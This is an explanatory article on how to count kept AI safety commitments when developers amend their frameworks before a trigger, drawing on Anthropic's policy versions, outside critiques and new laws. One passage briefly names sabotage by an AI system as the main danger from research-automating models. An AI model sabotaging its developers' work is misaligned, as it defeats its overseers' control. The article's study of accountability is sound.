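# Counting pre-emptive weakening in tallies of kept AI safety commitments

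## Safety frameworks, their versions and how adherence is counted

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish written commitments about how they will handle severe risks from those models. Outside researchers and auditors can check whether developers keep these commitments, but the developers can usually rewrite them. A pre-emptive weakening is a change that lowers a requirement before it comes due. It lets a developer do less than it first promised and still comply with the revised text. A tally of kept commitments therefore depends on whether it measures the developer's conduct against the earlier wording or the later one.

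### What a framework contains

Most of these commitments appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, and four more joined later.

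By December 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as companies that signed in Seoul but have no framework. No tally of kept commitments can cover these companies until they publish a text to score.

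METR found that nine of the twelve documents set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. Nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve provide for the developer to update the document. Frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

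### Conditional commitments and their triggers

The typical promise in a safety framework has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Amazon's framework follows this form closely. When tests show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) reversed the form by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safety and security measures were in place.

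The trigger of such a commitment is the event that requires the company to act. Some triggers are easy to observe. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, at the end of a training run. Calendar triggers are even simpler. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Other triggers depend on facts that outsiders can hardly see, such as what evidence a company has about its competitors. In the same document, Anthropic commits to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one.

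Even a numerical trigger can be disputed. Version 3.4 has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double its baseline pace, for reasons plausibly connected to automation. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market prospectus that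 it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Anyone scoring the commitments attached to that threshold has to choose a date between July and November or follow the developer's own determination. One of the commitments explicitly uses the developer's determination. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold.

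### Frameworks as versioned documents

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and lists reasons for revising it, including new knowledge about AI capabilities and better safety techniques. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect the same day the public first sees it.

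The version history below combines the list that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy updates page with the changelog in the policy itself.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes, as Anthropic describes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New capability thresholds; less prescriptive testing and safeguard rules; interval for full assessments up from three months to six |
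| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development by state programmes; AI research threshold split into two levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Wider exclusion of company insiders from the threats that one security standard must guard against |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; new risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause development in other circumstances |
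| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined rules for updates between risk reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff received them; duty to disclose redactions |

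The updates page, last dated 26 May 2026, ends at version 3.3. Version 3.4 followed six weeks later and is listed first in METR's *Published company policies*. The passages Zinner quoted from the policy on 12 November match the wording of version 3.4.

Version 1.0 lasted almost thirteen months, while the five versions from 3.0 to 3.4 all took effect within twenty weeks. Amendments can strengthen commitments as well as weaken them, so a scorer has to read each one. The major change came in version 3.0, when Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers, and version 3.4 narrowed the circulation of one document but added a duty to disclose redactions.

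Other developers revise less often. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how much of this change developers disclose, Zhu (2026) counted five versions from xAI, four from Google DeepMind and two each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text at the same address or under the same label, and two of those replacements changed what a commitment required. A scorer who notes only "version 2" may therefore be unable to say later which text that was. Keeping a dated copy of the file avoids this problem.

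### How an adherence score is built

Several published assessments grade the quality of the frameworks rather than whether developers kept to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents and found that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would reach 54%, three times the median. A developer could keep every promise in its framework, or ignore them all, whatever score the framework received.

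To measure adherence, a scorer first splits the text into commitments. Zhu defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", and also counts plain descriptions of current practice. By that definition, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy contains 73 commitments, version 2.2 has 69 and version 3.0 has 61. How the scorer divides the text affects the result. If a developer keeps nine out of ten commitments, it scores 90%. If the scorer splits the broken commitment into three broken ones, the same conduct scores 9 out of 12, or 75%.

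The scorer then finds the commitments that came due in the period under review and judges each of those as kept or broken. Anthropic's own disclosures supply an example of every outcome:

- **Not due.** Before version 3.0, Anthropic had to write a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models once a model crossed a certain AI research threshold. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. On that determination the commitment never came due, and Anthropic neither kept it nor broke it.
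- **Kept.** When it launched the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it. It published one for Opus 4.6. This promise stood outside the framework, so a tally has to state whether it covers such promises.
- **Broken.** In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval in version 1.0 had run out.

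When Anthropic disclosed the late tests, it also announced that version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The tests were late under version 1.0, but the same timing would have been well before the deadline under version 2.0.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether developers have kept many of their commitments. Amazon, for example, promised "appropriate" safeguards, and a critic and the company could look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are appropriate. A scorer can leave such items out of the calculation and report how many there were, because counting them as kept would reward vagueness.

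What remains is a division:

*adherence score = commitments kept ÷ commitments that came due and could be judged*

The numerator is the number of commitments the developer met. The denominator includes standing duties, such as keeping a particular post filled, but includes conditional commitments only if their trigger occurred. Recurring duties need their own rule, because a report due every six months could count as one commitment for the year or as two, and a developer that missed one of the two reports would score differently under each rule.

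The share of commitments counted as kept depends on which version of the framework is used. Amending what a commitment requires can change whether the developer kept it, which affects the numerator, and amending its trigger can change whether it came due, which affects the denominator.

Existing review arrangements may not settle which version of a policy to use. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it adhered to "this policy's main procedural commitments". The clause does not specify which version the reviewer should apply if the policy changed during the year, as it did four times between April and July 2026.

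### Ten commitments, two scores

A hypothetical developer has a framework with ten commitments, all due when it releases a new model on 1 June. One requires it to give outside testers four weeks with the model before release, and another requires it to publish its test results on the day of release. In mid-May the developer amends these two commitments to give testers two weeks and publish the results within thirty days. It leaves the other eight unchanged.

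The developer then gives the testers exactly two weeks, publishes the results on 20 June and meets the eight unchanged commitments in full. The same conduct scores 10 of 10 (100%) against the new text and 8 of 10 (80%) against the old. The developer broke no commitment in the version that applied on 1 June. The dates don't show why it made the changes. It may have wanted an earlier release, or it may have learned from a previous model that testers finish within two weeks.

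The gap between the scores is the share of commitments that came due which the developer met under the new wording but not the old. Here that is two out of ten, or 20 percentage points. If forty commitments had come due, the same two amendments would have moved the score by only 5 points.

If the developer had instead amended the triggers so that the two commitments applied only to models larger than the one it released, neither would have come due under the new text. The score against that text would be 8 of 8, still 100%, but a reader who saw only the percentage could not tell that two commitments had dropped out of the count.

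A scorer can judge a developer's conduct against the text in force, meaning the version that applied on the day the developer acted, or against an original text, meaning an earlier version chosen as the fixed standard. A scorer who uses an original text has to name the version, because for Anthropic "original" might mean version 1.0 of 2023 or version 2.2 of 2025. The third option is to score the same conduct against both texts and publish two figures.

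## When an amendment counts as a pre-emptive weakening

An amendment to a safety framework is a pre-emptive weakening if it passes three tests:

1. Direction: it lowers what a commitment demands.
2. Timing: it takes effect before the trigger, or before anyone has established a breach of the old text.
3. Conduct: what the developer then does meets the new text but falls short of the old one, or may fall short of it.

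The direction test distinguishes amendments that lower a commitment's demands from those that only make them different. A developer might replace a weak test for dangerous capabilities with a harder one, and then run only the harder one. It would not meet the old text, which named the weak test, but it would not have lowered its demands on itself. Changes that affect only wording don't count either, because Zhu treats a change as material only if it alters how a commitment binds, for example its scope, trigger or strength.

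If direction were the only test, too many amendments would count. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Some of those changes may never have affected whether a developer kept its word, because the commitment did not come due or the developer kept meeting the old standard. Suppose the hypothetical developer that cut the time it promised testers from four weeks to two had still given them five. The amendment would have weakened the framework, but the developer would have kept the commitment under either version. The conduct test excludes such cases, so they don't affect a comparison of scores.

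The timing test is needed because an amendment cannot undo a breach already on record. If a developer misses a deadline, admits it and then extends the deadline, it has still broken the commitment that was in force when the original deadline passed. The test covers both the trigger and the breach because months can pass between them. A duty to secure a model may come due when tests reveal a dangerous ability, long before anyone checks whether the security is good enough. An amendment in that interval can still change how a later scorer judges the developer. A breach counts as established only if it has a public basis, such as the developer's admission or a finding by a reviewer with access.

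Whether an amendment counts as a pre-emptive weakening does not depend on the developer's motive. "Pre-emptive" describes when the developer made the change, and the effect on the developer's score is the same whatever the reason. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, so scorers who required proof would count almost nothing, while scorers who presumed intent would be accusing developers based only on timing. Zhu likewise draws no conclusion about intent when developers do not announce a change.

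### The insider amendment of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic changed one footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight days before it released a model the footnote applied to. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. The baseline, ASL-2, included security that could stop most opportunistic attackers.

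ASL-3 had two parts. The deployment standard required safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts to misuse a model. The security standard required strong protection against theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that give it its abilities. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Both parts applied once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security standard also applied to any model able to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.

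The security standard listed the attackers Anthropic had to guard against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. A footnote limited the promise about employees. The table compares the footnote's wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) with that in version 2.2.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
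|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises controls against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of the types of insider | None | Based on access to "systems that process model weights" |

Under the new definitions, a basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access to those systems. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to an employee's access, not skill. The definitions overlap, since an employee who has no access but can request it temporarily fits both.

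Anthropic said in the changelog that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. The few employees who could steal the weights did not change that risk much. For models that could automate research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft. On its updates page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

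On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, publicly objected to the amendment the next day. He argued that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it, and he doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could access them. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase might cover everyone whose access to the weights was not limited to a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the staff.

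If so, the exclusion could also undermine protections that remained in the text. Organised cybercrime groups were still in scope, and they often break in by hacking an employee and using their access. A company that cannot stop an employee from stealing the weights may not be able to stop a criminal who has taken over the employee's account. Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that partly address this problem. Any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

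Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's two reasons. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for purposes unrelated to weapons, and the stolen copy could then spread widely. A hostile or less careful group that obtained a model able to automate research might develop AI much faster. But he had some sympathy for the view that security mattered less for the weapons threshold, and he did not think a temporary lapse with Opus 4 was itself a serious danger. He credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes, and thought most other companies had worse policies.

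The meaning of "insider" later caused a separate dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic probably fell short even of the amended text, because other companies host its weights and the policy still required protection against those companies' corporate espionage teams. A commenter who referred to the policy as "our RSP" replied that the May amendment had put this scenario out of scope. If that is right, the exclusion for "insiders" extends well beyond Anthropic's own staff to some people at the hosting companies.

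The amendment passes the direction test on any of these readings, because Anthropic first promised controls against most insider risk and then only against insiders without the relevant access.

The amendment also passes the timing test. ASL-3 was triggered as soon as Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, and the company's report does not give the date when this happened with Opus 4. The amendment came before the trigger if that date was after 14 May, and before anyone had established a breach even if it was earlier.

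Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 as a precaution because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the standard. The commitment still applied because, as Anthropic explained when it announced the protections, its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

### Whether Anthropic met the old footnote

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new footnote but not the old one, since otherwise the company would have had little reason to change it. He also listed ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

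- It might have had measures that met the old standard for a time but cost too much to keep up.
- It might have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect.
- An extra security assessment, which the policy did not require, might have found a gap late on, and Anthropic might have covered it with temporary measures until the amendment.
- It might have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped not, because the decision would then have come no more than eight days before the release.

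Version 2.1 allowed interim measures if Anthropic could not apply ASL-3 immediately. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not with the public. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if no interim measure was adequate. The company could therefore have lacked the permanent controls in early May and still have kept its commitment.

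Outsiders do not know what prompted the amendment, how many employees could request access the day before it, which controls applied to them or whether Anthropic approved any interim measures. The company's security report does not settle the matter, because it compares Anthropic's controls only with version 2.2. Even someone with full information would have to judge whether those controls dealt with "most" insider risk.

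On this evidence, the amendment is a possible pre-emptive weakening. Its direction and timing are clear enough, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company's conduct fell short of version 2.1. Zhu's count of 230 does not include the amendment because Anthropic had published a redline, a copy marking every change from the previous version, and Zhu did not trace redlined revisions for that count.

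### An amendment after an admitted shortfall

Anthropic's October 2024 change to its testing interval is different, because the company admitted that its latest tests were three days late. It said the delay had allowed its teams to improve them. Its review of how well it had followed version 1.0 also found three other shortfalls:

- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
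- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as generating several answers and choosing the best.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that version 1.0 called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. In three of the four, it changed the rule it had not met: it doubled the three-month interval, resolved the ambiguity about the tasks and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it said it was now tracking the gaps systematically.

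The longer interval was not a pre-emptive weakening of the deadline Anthropic had already missed, because the company admitted the delay on the day the new version took effect. But the new interval also applied to later tests. If Anthropic had finished a later round after five months, it would have met the new six-month limit but missed the old three-month one, so the same amendment would be a pre-emptive weakening for that round. A scorer therefore has to apply the timing test each time a commitment comes due.

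The two episodes also differ in what Anthropic disclosed. When it published the new rule in October 2024, it admitted that it had missed the old one. In May 2025 it published the old and new rules but did not say whether it had been meeting the old one.

### Hard cases

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require a pause. This change did not weaken any requirement, so it fails the direction test and does not count as a pre-emptive weakening.

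Another clarification in the same version is harder to classify. Version 3.0 had set a threshold that would be reached when AI compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified the pace of improvement. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling that pace, and Anthropic probably chose the reading that is harder to trigger. If the other reading was also reasonable, conduct that might have violated the old text could comply with the new one, which makes the change a possible weakening.

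A developer's label for an amendment does not decide whether it counts as a pre-emptive weakening. In the changelog for version 2.0, under a heading that began with "Clarified", Anthropic also reported removing an ASL-2 commitment to protect its models against distillation attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to train a copy.

Some amendments loosen a commitment after new evidence emerges. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 protections for a model that succeeded at half of a list of autonomy tasks. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led to further testing and faster preparation, explaining that it no longer believed such abilities required ASL-3.

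Anthropic may well have been right, in which case the old rule would have imposed expensive protections for little benefit. The change still passes the direction test, because an adherence score does not depend on whether the promise was worth keeping. A published score can include the developer's reasons so that readers can judge the change.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the ASL-3 safeguards less prescriptive 219 days before the release of Opus 4. Despite that gap, the change can count as a pre-emptive weakening where an old, specific requirement was stricter than the new text. Any time limit would be arbitrary and would encourage developers to weaken their commitments early. A change made well in advance does give critics more time to respond, so the length of the gap is worth publishing.

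An amendment can tighten a commitment in some cases and loosen it in others. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, while version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The new rule is stricter for a model that passes the fixed tests but raises other concerns, and looser for a model that fails a fixed test Anthropic considers too cautious.

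Zhu codes mixed changes as weakenings and flags them, which works for a study of how texts change. Scoring adherence also requires looking at what the developer did. The amendment counts as a pre-emptive weakening if the developer's conduct violated only the part of the old text that the amendment loosened. If the conduct would have complied with both versions, the amendment does not affect the score.

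Zhu notes that the second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Anthropic's version 2.2 has a similar clause. Neither company has used this exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that such clauses tie a company's standards to its competitors' practices instead of the absolute level of risk.

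Adding an exception weakens a commitment, but it doesn't lead the developer to fall short of the old text until the developer uses it. A scorer can record the weakening when the exception is added and, if the developer later uses the exception, check whether the developer's conduct falls short of the old text.

### The counterfactual problem

Even when the facts are public, comparing a developer's conduct with the old text does not show what it would have done without the amendment. The hypothetical developer reduced the required time for testers from four weeks to two, then gave them exactly two. This fell short of the old text, but had that text remained in force, the developer might have delayed the release and given them the full four weeks. The conduct test therefore compares actual behaviour with the old wording and does not show that the developer would have broken its promise.

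Often a scorer cannot make even this comparison, because outsiders usually can't check the quality of a company's internal security the way they can check a publication date. The outside reviews Anthropic promised might not have helped, because under versions 2.1 and 2.2 they were to focus on procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

Because of this uncertainty, an amendment may not show up in the scores. Suppose ten commitments came due and a developer clearly met nine of them under both the old text and the text in force. It weakened the tenth, a security standard, and met the new version, but nobody knows whether it met the old one. The developer scores 10 of 10 against the text in force. If the scorer leaves out the tenth commitment, the developer scores 9 of 9 against the old text, which is also 100%. Reporting the score against the old text as a range from 90% to 100% shows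 the uncertainty.

Three observable signs can help a scorer decide which amendments to investigate.

The number of days between the amendment and the trigger is the easiest factor to calculate. Anthropic loosened parts of its policy 219, 52 and 8 days before it released Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the change at 52 days, which dropped a promise to define ASL-4 evaluations ahead of time. These figures run to the release date, so the gap to the actual trigger may have been shorter.

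If a developer amends a rule shortly before applying it, the developer is more likely to have known what the new text would have to allow. But developers also examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so well-founded corrections tend to appear then too. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model and introduced more than 100 new security controls. During that work, its staff could have discovered that the old footnote was impractical, or that they would not meet it in time.

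If a developer changes several rules at once before a release, and every change makes that release easier, the pattern deserves more attention than a mixture of tighter and looser rules. A single loosening is weaker evidence of pre-emptive weakening, because about three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced loosened a rule.

How much notice a company gives of an amendment affects what outsiders can find out before the trigger. Version 2.1 set no minimum period between publishing an amendment and applying it. With several weeks' notice, outsiders could have asked whether the company was complying with the old footnote while it still applied.

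None of these signs can confirm that a developer failed to meet the old requirement. A developer could provide much better evidence by stating, with each amendment, whether it was meeting that requirement the day before the change.

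## Scoring against the text in force when the developer acted

The simplest way to handle an amendment is to score the developer only against the text in force when it acted. Under this rule, it would not matter whether Anthropic ever met its old insider footnote, because the new one already applied when the company released Claude Opus 4.

Four premises support the rule:

1. The developer reserved the right to amend its framework, so nobody could take the first wording as final.
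2. The developer's staff can only follow the text they have.
3. Developers wrote their early commitments before they knew much about the risks, and should improve them.
4. Once a developer has replaced a text, it no longer promises what the old text demanded.

### The right to amend

The update clauses that METR collected in December 2025 include six that name who reviews or approves a change:

| Developer | What the framework provides | Who reviews or approves a change |
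|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | New public text "before any changes take effect" | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI (version 2) | "a living document and will be updated" | Internal safety advisory group, then the usual decision-makers |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Update at least once a year | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Microsoft | New science may "remove the need for existing requirements" | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
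| Magic | "we may update this threshold upward over time" | Board, with input from outside advisers |
| G42 | A more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one | Executive leadership committee |

Anyone who read these clauses knew that the text could change. Someone who promises to lend a friend a car on Saturday, but reserves the right to cancel by Thursday, does not break the promise by cancelling on Wednesday. Likewise, a developer that follows its own stated procedure to amend a commitment has not breached it.

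The right to amend can have limits, though. Magic reserved the right to raise its threshold because public evidence might emerge that more capable models could spread freely without catastrophic risk. That reason would not justify raising the threshold simply to avoid testing. It also matters whether a developer gives notice of a change. By 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but, as Zhu found, no longer covered models that merely match the frontier. Even readers who knew Meta might update its framework would have expected a new version to have a new number.

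Even an amendment that followed all the rules shows only that the developer was free to change its commitment. Someone deciding how far to rely on the developer's next promise may want to know how often it has made such changes.

### Following and improving the current text

An engineer preparing a release needs one set of rules. If the company now requires two weeks of outside testing, an engineer who arranges two weeks has followed the policy. This is a good reason to judge staff by the current text, but a weaker reason to judge the company by it, because the company wrote both the old text and the new one and decided when to switch.

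The case for letting developers improve their commitments is stronger, because a developer held to every early guess, such as Anthropic's first autonomy threshold, would waste effort on some risks and neglect others.

A rigid text can also distort how a company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave this as a reason for the rewrite in version 3.0. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have dangerous capabilities. Admitting that they did could have forced a slowdown while competitors continued. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

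Scorers could add to the same pressure by marking down every loosening. A developer might then keep the old words and interpret its test results generously, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than an amendment. But scoring against the current text gives a developer the same credit for a change that corrects a mistake as for one that removes an inconvenience, so a scorer who wants to reward learning has to examine the change itself.

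Zhu advises researchers who grade frameworks to state which version they graded and to grade again after a revision, since an old grade "measures a promise the developer no longer makes". That is sound advice for grading documents, but an adherence score covers a period of time, and other people may have relied on the old promise for part of it. Zhu also warns that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

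### What the law takes as the standard

California's SB 53 has given developers' frameworks legal force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires these companies to publish a framework, "comply with" it and review it at least once a year. A company that does not comply with "its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

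The statute does not mention earlier versions. On the natural reading, a company must comply with the framework it has when it acts, so it can lawfully avoid a penalty by amending a commitment before acting against it. If the change is a "material modification", the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define this term. The statute also sets no standard for the justification.

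The 30 days create a further problem for scorers. A developer could amend its framework on 1 June, release a model the same day and publish the amended text on 1 July. For that month, outsiders would be reading a version the developer regarded as replaced. It is unclear whether an unpublished amendment could excuse the developer during that time, since the developer must also publish its framework. More generally, Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Anthropic promises to publish each version on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the statute.

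New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) contains the same duty to comply and the same 30-day rule. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office that can make detailed rules, which might eventually clarify what a material modification is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to comply with it yet.

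Developers can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. Signatories must implement their frameworks and keep them at least "state-of-the-art", so a developer that never changed its text could fall short for that reason alone. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The developer must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

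Signatories must also assess their own adherence at least every twelve months after putting a model on the market, and record each instance of non-adherence since the last assessment, with reasons. If the framework changed in between, the Code does not specify which version to use. Because the AI Office receives every update, it could compare conduct with both the old and new texts even where the public cannot.

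The Code comes close to preventing last-minute amendments. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. But this deadline is in the rules for creating a framework, and the rules for updating one have no such deadline. Anthropic's change eight days before the release of Opus 4 would have missed a two-week deadline for updates.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

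All three regimes start from the developer's current framework. This makes sense for penalties, because it would be unfair to fine a company for conduct that its rules allowed at the time. A published score imposes no fine, so a scorer does not need to follow the law on this point.

### Reviews and grades based on the current text

Outsiders often lack the information to judge compliance. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that companies hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their frameworks. A separate "adequacy review" covers whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews.

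The proposal includes three ways to grade compliance:

- The reviewer applies the framework as written.
- The reviewer turns it into a list of controls and checks whether the company has implemented each one.
- The reviewer turns it into a set of processes and checks whether each reaches a target level of maturity.

With the second method, a promise to give outside testers two weeks might become a control that requires a log of when testers had access. The reviewer can then check the log instead of arguing about the promise. For the most thorough reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest an accounting firm working with domain experts to interview staff and examine both documents and technical systems.

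The longer a review period, the more likely the text is to change during it. Homewood and colleagues suggest reviews every twelve months for companies that want to go beyond the minimum. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, so a list of controls based on the first would have needed checking against four later versions. Unless the reviewer updated the list each time, they would be scoring against the original text rather than the text in force, perhaps without meaning to.

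Amendments could also weaken the consequences of a bad review. Under one option in the proposal, a company that fails in key areas would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complies. If the reviewer judges compliance against the framework's current text, the company can end the delay either by improving its conduct or by amending the framework.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such requirement.

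In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues instead graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

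These percentages grade the text, not conduct, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. But if a developer halves a requirement and meets the new one, its adherence score stays the same, while the grade for its framework may fall. Readers who see both figures can tell a demanding framework from an undemanding one. The method is coarse, however, and an amendment to a single footnote might not change the grade on any of the 65 criteria.

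### A developer that always amends first

The main objection to using the text in force is that a developer can guarantee itself a perfect score. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *n* commitments will come due this year, and the developer can amend each one before its trigger.
2. For each commitment, the developer decides what it will actually do.
3. Before the trigger, it rewrites the commitment to require exactly that, and then does it.
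4. Its conduct therefore meets the text in force every time, and its adherence score is *n* ÷ *n*, or 100%.

The proof holds whatever the developer decided to do in step 2. One company might give outside testers four weeks with a model and another might give them an afternoon. If each wrote its plan into its framework first, both would score 100%. Leaving out vague commitments would not catch the second company, because the rewritten commitments can be completely specific.

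The proof does not show that any developer behaves this way. It shows that a perfect score cannot rule it out.

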